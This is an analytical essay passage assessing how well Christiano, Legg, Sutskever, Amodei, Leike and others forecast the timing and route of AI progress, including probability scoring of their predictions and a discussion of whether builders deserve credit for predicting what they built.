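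So "slow" here is relative to people who expected something even faster. Christiano told Filan that his view was unusual in the world at large, but that among people who think about alignment he expected a relatively long interval. Anyone who credits him with a better forecast has to say which group's forecast it was better than.

Ngo concludes that events have vindicated Christiano's arguments for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. The years since GPT-3 support this. Language models improved step by step in public, and became commercially important well before they could threaten anyone's control of the world. But the interval Christiano estimated starts only when AI has doubled human productivity, and his recent forecasts for the last part of the transition are fast. In September 2026 he wrote that the full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from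 several months to several years. According to Raj, he thinks that once it happens, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the transformer. Patel reports that by November he saw a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In that case the transition could end more like Yudkowsky feared, even though its early part went as Christiano expected.

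A commenter on *What just happened?* adds that takeoff may be slow partly because it started early. If the companies had left language models alone for longer, more computing power would have been available when someone tried them, and the change could have been much more abrupt. If so, a gradual takeoff would be partly due to when people happened to begin, as well as to the general reasons Christiano gave.

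He did worse on dates. A year and a half after GPT-3, he told Filan that AI had a 5–10% chance of making most human work much faster, and then taking over most jobs, within ten years. He put the chance at about 25% within twenty years and 50% within forty. His 8% for the Mathematical Olympiad bet was also too low.

Christiano doesn't claim in his recent public statements to have foreseen all this. He introduces the near-term danger with "I now believe", and BetaKit recounts that in October 2026 he reminded reporters that AI couldn't string a sentence together a decade earlier, when he wrote the essay. His remark about what someone could have guessed in 1990 also suggests that he never thought of prosaic AGI as his own discovery.

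### The strategy built on the predictions

Ngo accepts both predictions but criticises what Christiano did with them. One of his complaints is that the essay treated work on prosaic AGI and the project of understanding intelligence as alternatives. Ngo thinks this overlooked the approach he now favours, which is to use a deep understanding of intelligence to align neural networks that other people had built without that understanding.

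Another complaint is that Christiano didn't publicly criticise OpenAI while he worked there. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby lists him among those who favoured the aggressive scaling of GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported it, so we can't count GPT-2 as his bet on scaling when we judge his foresight. That doesn't show he expected scaling to fail, since someone who worries about rapid progress may oppose a project because it is likely to work.

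Ngo also thinks that Christiano's defence of speeding up some AI work conflicts with his theory of takeoff. Christiano argued that investing early in language-model agents would slow progress later by reducing the overhang, the stock of unused resources or easy improvements that developers could exploit all at once. Ngo replies that if AI progress speeds up further progress, as Christiano's takeoff argument implies, accelerating it early should have compounding effects.

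The contradiction is weaker than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, people who make the overhang argument accept that dangerous AI will arrive sooner. They expect progress to be slower once AI is dangerous, because the world will have fewer chips at that earlier date. Another commenter doubted that this had worked out in practice, since AI that improves itself now seems likely to arrive just as investment in hardware is growing fastest.

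In a longer reply, the head of Anthropic's team for scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided) said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He found most of Christiano's arguments solid in retrospect, though not the ones about overhangs. He argued that researchers had to study human feedback first because it was the simple method, and without it they couldn't tell whether a more elaborate one added anything. He also thought Ngo had counted the harm from faster progress without seriously estimating the benefits. Ngo answered that nobody can estimate such benefits reliably, and that he worries most about how easily people talk themselves into believing in them.

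When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Ngo extended the criticism in a comment under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He wrote that their affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, himself and Christiano included, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Someone could agree with this and still trust Christiano's forecasts about technology.

Ngo has made some concessions about the work itself. He accepted that the InstructGPT comparison may greatly exaggerate the value of human feedback, because the smaller model had learned to produce answers that OpenAI's own raters liked. He also learned that Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of such work, had praised one of OpenAI's papers on human feedback, apparently for measuring how the method fails when applied too strongly. Ngo said this moved him slightly from thinking the research had predictably gone wrong towards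 thinking it had been a reasonable bet at the time.

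## Legg's forecast of the date, and whether a right date shows skill

Christiano did better at predicting how people would build AGI than when. Shane Legg has the opposite reputation. His admirers credit him with predicting, around the turn of the century, that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and with keeping to that date for 25 years, even though the researchers around him thought it absurd for most of that time.

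Legg (2009) reviewed his predictions in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post published on 7 December 2009. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in London, and he co-founded DeepMind the following year. He wrote that for ten years he had expected "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. That was still his most likely year (the mode), but his average (the mean) was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

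On 31 December 2011 he left the prediction unchanged, in a post that Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, later read back to him. It describes a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervenes. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time can't be negative and very late dates are more likely than very early ones. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that bell curve, then

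$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

The mode is 14 years after 2011 and the mean is 17. Their ratio, $17/14$, equals $e^{3\sigma^2/2}$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.36 and the median is about 15.9 years. On this curve, the chance of AGI was 50% by about 2027 and 57% by 2028.

People usually retell the forecast as "50% by 2028". TIME traced that version in 2023 to an interview Legg gave to LessWrong in 2011, in which he did name 2028 as his 50% date. So the retelling is faithful to the interview and only slightly off from the blog. The two versions differ much more at the extremes:

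| Chance of human-level AI | by 2018 | by 2028 | by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong interview, 2011 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Blog post's log-normal curve, 2011 | 1% | 57% | over 99% |

Both versions exclude catastrophes, so that exclusion can't explain the gap. The 2009 interval is close to the blog's curve, since a log-normal with the same mode and mean, counted from 2009, puts about 87% of its probability between 2018 and 2036. The middle of Legg's forecast stayed steady, but his stated confidence differs between the versions.

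The 2011 post also contains a nearer, more testable prediction. Legg expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, though it didn't process sound. One LessWrong commenter thought a serious attempt could have succeeded by 2019. It seems fair to call the prediction a near miss, about three years late.

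### Where the date came from

Legg told Patel in October 2023 that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make an algorithm that could use them more valuable, so people would look for one. Finding it would then make computing and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. He expected that sometime in the 2020s people would be able to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

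This is a good description of how language models came about. However, Legg's 2009 post relies on computing power and neuroscience, and doesn't mention the growth of data. He may well have had the data argument in mind in 2001, but the post is better evidence of his reasoning than what he remembered after GPT-4.

The computing half of the 2009 argument held up well. Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about $10^{18}$ calculations per second by 2020. The fastest machine at the end of that year, Japan's Fugaku, reached about $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ on the benchmark he used, and an American machine passed $10^{18}$ in 2022. His forecast for 2020 was too high by a factor of a little over two, which is a small error for a quantity that had been growing roughly a thousandfold per decade.

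Hans Moravec based his forecast that brain-scale computing would be affordable in the 2020s on an estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain. He judged that a computer needs about $10^9$ instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its equivalent at $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

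A date for the hardware is hard to turn into a date for AI. Supercomputers passed $10^{14}$ calculations per second around 2005, and nothing like AGI followed. Moravec could answer that researchers need cheap computers to experiment on, but then the forecast depends on a guess about how cheap they must be. Yudkowsky makes this objection with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the minimum IQ today. Legg partly conceded the point in 2009 when he wrote that computing was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

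Legg based his answer to that question on how the brain works. Leading neuroscientists had told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning. It seemed to use something like temporal difference learning, in which an animal or program keeps predicting its future reward and corrects each prediction using the next one. Explaining the cortex was harder, and Legg didn't expect neuroscientists to do it soon. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" good enough to do the cortex's job.

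In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his choice of people had quite likely biased the result. He also doubted that cognitive science would help anyone build AGI. He may have been right about that, but neuroscience also contributed little to the transformer. Agreement among a few like-minded friends doesn't justify 90% confidence, and the wider spread in his LessWrong interview is much easier to defend.

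### The bet on virtual worlds

Legg's date didn't depend on any particular training method, but he had strong views about the method too. In his doctoral thesis of 2008 he defined intelligence as the ability to do well in many different environments. He and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, wrote this as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment such as a game, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Anyone who takes this formula as a guide to training will want a huge supply of environments for agents to act in. A pile of text is not the obvious place to start.

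Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, summarised a talk that Legg gave in London that October. Legg imagined that by the early 2020s researchers would understand both deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning, and the brain's reinforcement learning. Many groups would then be working on "brain-like AGI architectures", and the most promising would get access to the largest supercomputers. Nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make the result safe. He was right about the supercomputers and the missing theory, but the architecture that succeeded was not very brain-like. In his 2011 interview, LessWrong asked him for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and apply its understanding of one game to another. Someone relying on that milestone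 in 2020 would have overlooked GPT-3, which was not such a machine.

DeepMind put these ideas into practice. Richard Ngo, who worked there until 2020, told the physicist Steve Hsu that the company did little work on language in his time. Most of that work used language to steer agents around simulated environments. Ngo attributed this to Legg sharing Hassabis's belief in grounding, and said the two had made a "very big bet on embodiment", meaning agents that learn by acting in a world. After AlphaGo, the natural next step was to give agents richer worlds to play in. Gaia, the AGI team's virtual world, was one result.

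The bet outlasted GPT-3 by some time, even as DeepMind began building its own language models. Google DeepMind (2021) described XLand, a simulated 3D world that could generate billions of different tasks. Its developers reasoned that agents trained by reinforcement learning had failed to generalise because they had too few tasks to learn from. Their training programme came close to putting Legg's formula into practice. By 2024, DeepMind's researchers were starting from the success of language models and trying to connect them to virtual worlds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) acknowledged that competence in language alone had proved easier for AI than perceiving and acting.

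The case for Legg is stronger on method than this history suggests. Patel pointed out to Legg that his thesis had proposed measuring intelligence partly by how well a machine fills in missing words, which is close to how developers now train language models. Legg replied that recent events were "very aligned" with the thesis. The thesis built on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts what will happen next by considering every program that could have produced its observations so far, giving more weight to shorter ones, and then searches for the actions that should bring the most reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it implies that a good enough predictor of sequences provides most of what a general agent needs, and that search and reinforcement learning can supply the rest. The "temporal generative models" of the 2009 post would have served as the predictor,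 and GPT-2, a generative model of sequences, appeared within the ten years Legg had allowed.

So Legg had a theory in which prediction comes first and reward second, as in today's models, but he lacked the belief that text would be enough to train the predictor. When Patel asked whether filling in words had struck him as an especially fruitful thing to train for, Legg answered by explaining the theory. DeepMind's choices around 2018 suggest that filling in words had not struck him that way.

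### Has the target moved?

The 2009 forecast doesn't define "roughly human level AGI". In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would certainly be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He told Patel in 2023 that AGI meant a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, he would give a machine a broad range of tasks and then let people search for ordinary ones it still failed. He also told Patel that something fundamental had changed with language models, because developers now knew how to build systems with some degree of understanding. He thought the models still lacked episodic memory (the ability to remember a specific event after hearing of it once) and needed search to get beyond their training data, but he saw no big obstacles to fixing either problem.

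ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported that Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, without the qualifier "minimal", and said that practical deployment was "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, an interview released on 11 December 2025, he distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later.

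Minimal AGI is nearly what Legg had described to Patel two years earlier, so he hasn't lowered the bar since 2023. It is impossible to tell whether he lowered it between 2009 and 2023. If "human level" in 2009 included matching the best human scientists, Legg's even-odds date would now be between 2031 and 2034, which is still within his original 90% interval but well after 2027.

Keeping the same figure for so long has a less obvious consequence. The 2011 curve gave AGI a 43% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as CNA reported. If it still hasn't arrived at the end of the year, the old curve leaves only a 24% chance that it will come in the following two:

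$$\frac{0.57-0.43}{1-0.43} \approx 0.24.$$

In September Legg was still comfortable with 50%, and Inc. Russia reports that he raised it to 65% in November. A forecaster who repeats the same probability as the deadline approaches has become more optimistic about the pace of progress, so Legg's "unchanged" forecast had in effect changed, though he had good reasons for this.

Inc. Russia attributes the increase to several scientific results obtained with AI, including, it says, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude. Such results belong on Legg's list for full AGI. If machines can do some of the hardest things on that list before they can do everything an ordinary office worker does, "minimal" and "full" AGI may not arrive in the order he expects, and a single date for human-level AI becomes harder to score.

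### What one good date proves

The forecast is therefore still open, though it looks far better than it did. Legg told TIME that the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had once thought him "pretty crazy" to make it. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If AGI does arrive on time, we still have to ask how much skill the forecast showed.

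A correct date would be partly luck. If fifty people each picked a year at random between 2010 and 2110, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of them came within three years of the right one. Legg's timescale was also common among people working on AGI. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* reports that, in a collection of old AI predictions, 54% of those from people working on AGI put AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. In 2009, Legg's dates of 2025 and 2028 were 16 and 19 years ahead. But unlike forecasters who always say "about twenty years", Legg did not keep moving his date.

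Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher in AI safety, makes the strongest argument against drawing lessons from such a success. He thinks Moravec and Legg were the only two people who anticipated the present takeoff far in advance, and for essentially the right reasons. But he argues that he would have been correct to give them only a little credence at the time, because for each of them there were dozens of forecasters who turned out wrong, and no evidence then available showed which ones were right. Even around 2018, after researchers at Baidu had published early evidence that language models improve predictably with scale, he thinks an impartial observer should have changed their mind only moderately. OpenAI itself wasn't yet convinced about training on text. On this view, reasoning can't remove all uncertainty about the future.

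His post first credited Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, and he corrected the name to Legg after realising he had confused the two. Before readers had taken in the correction, a commenter agreed that "Moravec and Leike got the AI situation most correct". The mistake was innocent, but it shows that a reputation for forecasting can spread among people who haven't looked up the forecast.

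Oldenziel may be too generous to Moravec, whom he praises for making few forecasts that turned out wrong. Moravec expected robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard by about 2010, of a mouse by 2020 and of a person only by 2040. He forecast computing power well, but the machines that used it were very different from the robots he expected.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang go further than Oldenziel in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), arguing that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Careful forecasters know that their evidence is noisy, so they rarely predict anything far from the usual outcome. When an extreme event happens, the people who predicted it are therefore more likely to be careless forecasters, who make extreme predictions often. Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments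 and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

In a made-up example, an event happens 5% of the time, and 100 careful and 100 careless forecasters try to predict it. A careful forecaster predicts it in 10% of the cases where it is about to happen and in 0.5% of the cases where it isn't. A careless one predicts it 30% of the time regardless. When the event occurs, about 10 careful and 30 careless forecasters have predicted it, so a forecaster who was right is three times as likely to be careless as careful. Yet a careful forecaster's predictions come true about half the time, and a careless one's only 5% of the time.

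A forecaster's other predictions help show whether a correct one reflects skill. Legg does fairly well on this test. He didn't make many dramatic forecasts, and he kept to one date for AGI rather than giving several. He was close on computing speed and a few years early on proto-AGI. His narrow 90% interval is the main sign of the overconfidence Denrell and Fang describe. Suppose the field in 2011 gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 70% chance of arriving after 2040. Legg's blog curve gives 69% and 5%. He would then score 2.2 bits better than the field if AGI comes by 2030, but 3.9 bits worse if it comes after 2040.

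Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. Looking back on this mistake, he still knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. The few who did predict it, such as Kurzweil, also made forecasts, like a Singularity around 2045, that seemed to Aaronson too precise to come from any sound method. The learning theorist Misha Belkin commented that in 2010 researchers in his field thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory implied that no method should make such progress possible in the foreseeable future.

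But Aaronson also criticizes his own reasoning. He had thought that saying "thousands of years, for all I know" expressed radical uncertainty, and he now sees that in practice it meant assuming nothing would change. He had demanded proof only from the people who expected a dramatic change. He also recalls being struck in 2014 by the idea that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason.

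Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a different conflict in the comments. Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to him to rest on little more than the assumption that exponential curves continue, but many had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than his own. Over time, Norvig has leaned towards trusting Kurzweil. That is reasonable given a long record, but it would be much less so after a single correct forecast.

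Oldenziel thinks he should have given AGI within fifty years more than a 10% chance well before he did. That seems to me a low bar, but the computing trend was public and was enough to justify a figure above 10%. Someone in 2009 who saw a one-in-four chance that the right algorithms would follow within a decade or so of cheap, brain-scale computing would have put AGI at roughly 25% by the mid-2030s. This is far below Legg's 90%, but it would still have justified a good deal of work on safety. One commenter on Oldenziel's post foresaw more of the route to AGI than Legg did, but less about its timing. In 2016 he gave about a 20% chance that scaled-up deep learning would be enough for AGI, but his median date was after 2035 because he expected it to need far more computing.

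If Legg's date proves right, that will support his reasoning about computing power and the incentive to use it, but it will be much weaker evidence for his other judgements. For example, TIME reported in 2023 that he gave a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended, but a graph of supercomputer speeds provides no evidence for that estimate.

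## Sutskever and the people who built language models: belief shown by action

Shane Legg published a date for AGI, and his company then built virtual worlds. Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, is not known for an early date, but he was training neural networks to write text in 2011, and he worked on several of the models that led to ChatGPT. His admirers treat this work as a prediction in itself. His papers are the best place to check that claim, because they have dates and fixed wording.

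### The papers from 2011 to 2018

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia articles, newspaper stories or machine-learning papers. A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Theirs had 4.9 million parameters and took five days to train on eight graphics processors. Its prediction error on Wikipedia was 1.60 bits per character, while Branwen puts people at about 0.7. To the researchers' surprise, it wrote mostly grammatical text and could close a bracket it had opened 30 characters earlier. But the text made no sense. Given "The meaning of life is", the network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

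They gave modest reasons for the work, such as compressing files and helping people with disabilities to use computers. Then, "more speculatively", they cited Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, for the idea that compressing text as far as possible requires an understanding equivalent to intelligence. A model can improve at first by learning spelling, grammar and simple associations, such as that "milk" often follows "cow", but after that it can improve only by understanding what the text means. Branwen made much the same argument nine years later. The three researchers also thought "brute force alone" might bring further gains in a network with billions of connections.

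This is the closest that any of Sutskever's papers discussed here comes to predicting general intelligence from text. But the argument is about a theoretical limit, and he and his coauthors didn't claim that a real network would get near it. Their results weren't strong evidence for scaling either. Ten times as much text improved the Wikipedia score only from 1.60 to 1.55, and enlarging a standard recurrent network had helped so little per parameter that they designed a new kind.

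*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a translation system made of two networks. The first read an English sentence and condensed it into 8,000 numbers. The second, a language model, used those numbers to write the French one word at a time. The researchers trained the pair on 12 million translated sentences. Five such systems together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a standard statistical system and 37.0 for the best existing system. The researchers had been convinced that the network would fail on long sentences, but it handled them once they reversed the order of the English words. This change also raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6.

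They predicted that the method would do well on many other problems that involve turning one sequence into another, given enough training data, and noted that question answering is one of them. That was a good prediction about language technology, but it wasn't about general intelligence. Their method also needed examples with the right answer attached. Pretraining can use so much of what people have written because it doesn't need such examples.

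Sutskever was bolder in person. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reported that he and a fellow speaker, Jeff, were confident that large ten-layer networks could equal people at any perception task that takes people a tenth of a second. The idea is that neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only about ten sequential steps, and a ten-layer network can perform as many. In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever told Beyer that his early work on training algorithms had taught him that a very large, deep network with a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed". But in remarks from 2015 quoted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he said there were "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever".

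The confidence applied mainly to labelled data. The 2014 paper describes it that way, and so do some University of Toronto course slides, which repeat the slogan "success is guaranteed" but add that unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, is "still very hard". So Sutskever had publicly committed to learning and scale, but not yet to learning from raw text.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network for a month on four GPUs to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. They wrote that it was "not immediately clear" whether such a low-level task would teach a network high-level ideas, but the network learned to represent sentiment. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the researchers had not trained it to do so. That unit alone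 classified 92.3% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, and when the researchers fixed its value to positive or negative, the network generated reviews with that sentiment.

They also found that, on Yelp's reviews of businesses, giving the final classifier 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved its accuracy by only a little over 1%. They called this a "capacity ceiling" and blamed it partly on the network having been trained only on text about products. This was a good diagnosis, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a much broader range of text.

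GPT-1 followed in June 2018, with Alec Radford as first author and Sutskever as last. They pretrained a transformer on several thousand books, then trained it a little further on each task. It beat the previous best results on nine of twelve language tasks. The paper was about language understanding and did not forecast general intelligence. The method wasn't entirely new, as Radford and colleagues had acknowledged in 2017. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le (Sutskever's co-author on the translation paper) had pretrained a network on text and then adapted it to particular tasks.

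None of these experiments used more than eight GPUs per model, so a well-funded laboratory could have run any of them on a hunch. *What just happened?* reports that OpenAI later used 10,000 GPUs for GPT-3. That took conviction, but GPT-2's results were already public by then.

### How Sutskever marked his own work

In December 2024 the NeurIPS conference gave the translation paper a Test of Time award for its "undeniable influence" on the field (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). Sutskever reviewed his 2014 slides in his acceptance talk.

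Sutskever thought the central ideas had held up: a large network, a large dataset, and a model that generates its output one piece at a time. He said his team had really believed that a model that predicted the next token well enough would capture the right distribution over whole sequences. He also showed the old slide on which he had claimed that success was guaranteed, and suggested that a charitable listener could say this had happened.

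Other parts had aged badly. The team had used a kind of recurrent network called an LSTM, which transformers have since replaced. He now thought it had been unwise to put each layer on its own GPU, though doing so had made training almost four times faster. The ten-layer argument was also limited to what a person can do in a fraction of a second, which excludes tasks like proving a theorem. Today's reasoning models get past this limit partly by writing out intermediate steps, which was not part of the 2014 argument.

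The talk was candid, but it makes the history look more planned than the papers do. In 2014 the team was applying its belief to translation. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024), Sutskever also told the audience that pretraining was approaching its limits, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on.

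### OpenAI's other bets

Judging by OpenAI's first years, Sutskever was probably not sure in 2015 that text was the route. In 2016 the company released Gym, a set of environments for reinforcement learning, and then Universe, which let agents practise on games and websites. It also trained agents to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In early 2018, a few months before GPT-1, Sutskever gave a lecture at MIT on meta-learning (learning how to learn) and self-play, in which agents improve by competing with each other.

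Sutskever liked self-play for a sensible reason. It offered a way to create models from computing power alone, without data, as he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He now thinks the older form was too narrow because it mostly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy.

These projects fit a general belief in scale, and the Dota agents used a great deal of computing power, but they don't fit the story that he saw text as the answer all along. He seems to have been very confident about learning and scale, and open-minded about what the networks should learn from. That is a reasonable position for the head of a research programme, but he earns less credit for foreseeing the route than if he had firmly chosen text early on.

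### Amodei and Radford

Dario Amodei came to the same belief through speech recognition. He told Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that in his first AI job, at Baidu, he tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and the results improved consistently. At first he assumed this was true only of speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and over the next few years he saw it again in Dota and robotics. The remark is good evidence of how Sutskever thought in 2015, though Amodei was recalling it eight years later.

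Yudkowsky and others credit Amodei with seeing where this would lead. The main evidence is his unpublished document on the "big blob of compute", whose date is uncertain. Richard Ngo puts it around 2018. Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he held the hypothesis in 2017, but also that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, which would date it to mid-2018. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020.

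These statements are consistent if he had the general idea by 2017, wrote it down around the time of GPT-1, and later saw it confirmed in careful measurements of language models. The document predates GPT-2 on either date, so it counts as foresight. But the order matters for the claim about text, because Amodei says GPT-1 convinced him about language. He had already seen in the abstract that predicting the next word could require arithmetic, or working out what a character in a story believes. GPT-1 showed that a network trained this way could do many other tasks after a little further training, which Amodei calls being "halfway to everywhere".

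The document wasn't about language models in particular. Amodei remembers listing about seven things that matter:

- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward
- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

This fits the later combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning better than Christiano's essay does, since it allows for both. But it gives no reason to prefer text. Amodei recalls that language was then one of several lines of work, alongside robotics and game-playing agents.

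He has also given a probability, which few of the builders have done. When he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would work out. If informed outsiders would have said 10%, his estimate scores 2.3 bits better than theirs. However, he gave this figure in 2026, when he had good reason to remember himself as early but not reckless.

In 2020, Amodei thought GPT-3 had captured much of the essence of language, and wondered whether developers should start spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. He counts this as a failure of foresight because further pretraining kept working so well. He may be too hard on himself, given how much reinforcement learning contributed to later models. He thinks he has been wrong about most theoretical questions, and that being right about 10% of them is enough to stand out.

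Radford is the hardest of the group to assess as a forecaster, because the evidence for him is almost entirely experimental. When it was unclear whether predicting text would teach a network anything general, he found out through the 2017 paper and GPT-1. Amodei's change of mind suggests that these experiments were more useful to the people around Radford than another essay arguing that the approach ought to work.

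### Leike, Irving and DeepMind's change of course

Jan Leike's claim rests on a talk that few people heard. In *What just happened?*, Ngo remembers him telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's. Ngo thinks Legg was almost the only other person at the company who was sympathetic. Ngo also calls Amodei and Leike "directionally correct", because progress was faster than almost anyone expected, but "literally wrong", because they thought AGI would be here by now.

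A forecast can miss in this way and still score better than the alternatives. Suppose Leike's six years was a median, with the same chance of AGI arriving each year, and most of his colleagues had a median of 40 years. If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2029, Leike will have given that window about 8% and his colleagues about 3%, so he would score roughly 1.5 bits better. The score depends on the shape of his forecast, though, which nobody outside the room knows.

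In the same year, Leike was working with Ngo and another colleague on training characters in a virtual world to follow written instructions. Judging by that project, an observer would have counted him among those who believed in training AI in simulated worlds.

Geoffrey Irving made the most specific claim in this group. In "Language Is Enough", a paper he wrote at OpenAI, he responded to Hassabis's worry about grounding. If he was right, a model doesn't need a body or a simulated world to learn about the physical one. Outsiders know the paper mainly through the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who says Irving reproduced it for his new colleagues when he moved to DeepMind.

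According to Mallaby, Irving knew that OpenAI had already built unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, though he wasn't free to say so. His advice to DeepMind was therefore based partly on results that his listeners couldn't see, which makes it more valuable to them but less impressive as foresight.

DeepMind's most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI, and had treated OpenAI's early language models as feats of engineering. Anyone at DeepMind could have read about GPT-1 and GPT-2, but Irving, who had come from OpenAI, got the company to change course and act on them. He and Jack Rae started Gopher, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a model trained with human feedback to hold a conversation. Demis Hassabis later admitted that he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy".

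### Does building something count as predicting it?

People who build language models risk years of work or a company's money on their predictions, so they probably mean what they say. But they also help cause what they predict, which can greatly change how much credit they deserve for predicting it.

Suppose that in 2018 a builder thinks training an enormous network on text has a 20% chance of leading to general AI, and outside experts put the chance at 5%. If it works, the builder scores $\log_2(0.20/0.05) = 2$ bits better than the experts. Now suppose the experts also see only a 10% chance that anyone will pay for the attempt, while the builder has already decided to make it. The experts' overall forecast falls to 0.5% while the builder's stays at 20%, so the gap grows to 5.3 bits. The extra 3.3 bits come entirely from the builder knowing their own plans. To measure insight into the technology,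 we should ask everyone what would happen *if* somebody made the attempt.

On that question the builders still did well. GPT-3's gains surprised most people, Branwen included, even after OpenAI had made the attempt.

How far a prediction fulfils itself also depends on what would have happened without the person who made it. The journalist Karen Hao argues that only OpenAI, with its founders, money and ideology, could have produced such enormous models. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling price of computing, which would eventually have let someone else afford the attempt. The earlier work by Dai and Le supports Ngo. If he is right, the builders made these models arrive sooner, but others would have tried the same method without them, so we should discount the builders' forecasts of timing more heavily than their forecasts of method.

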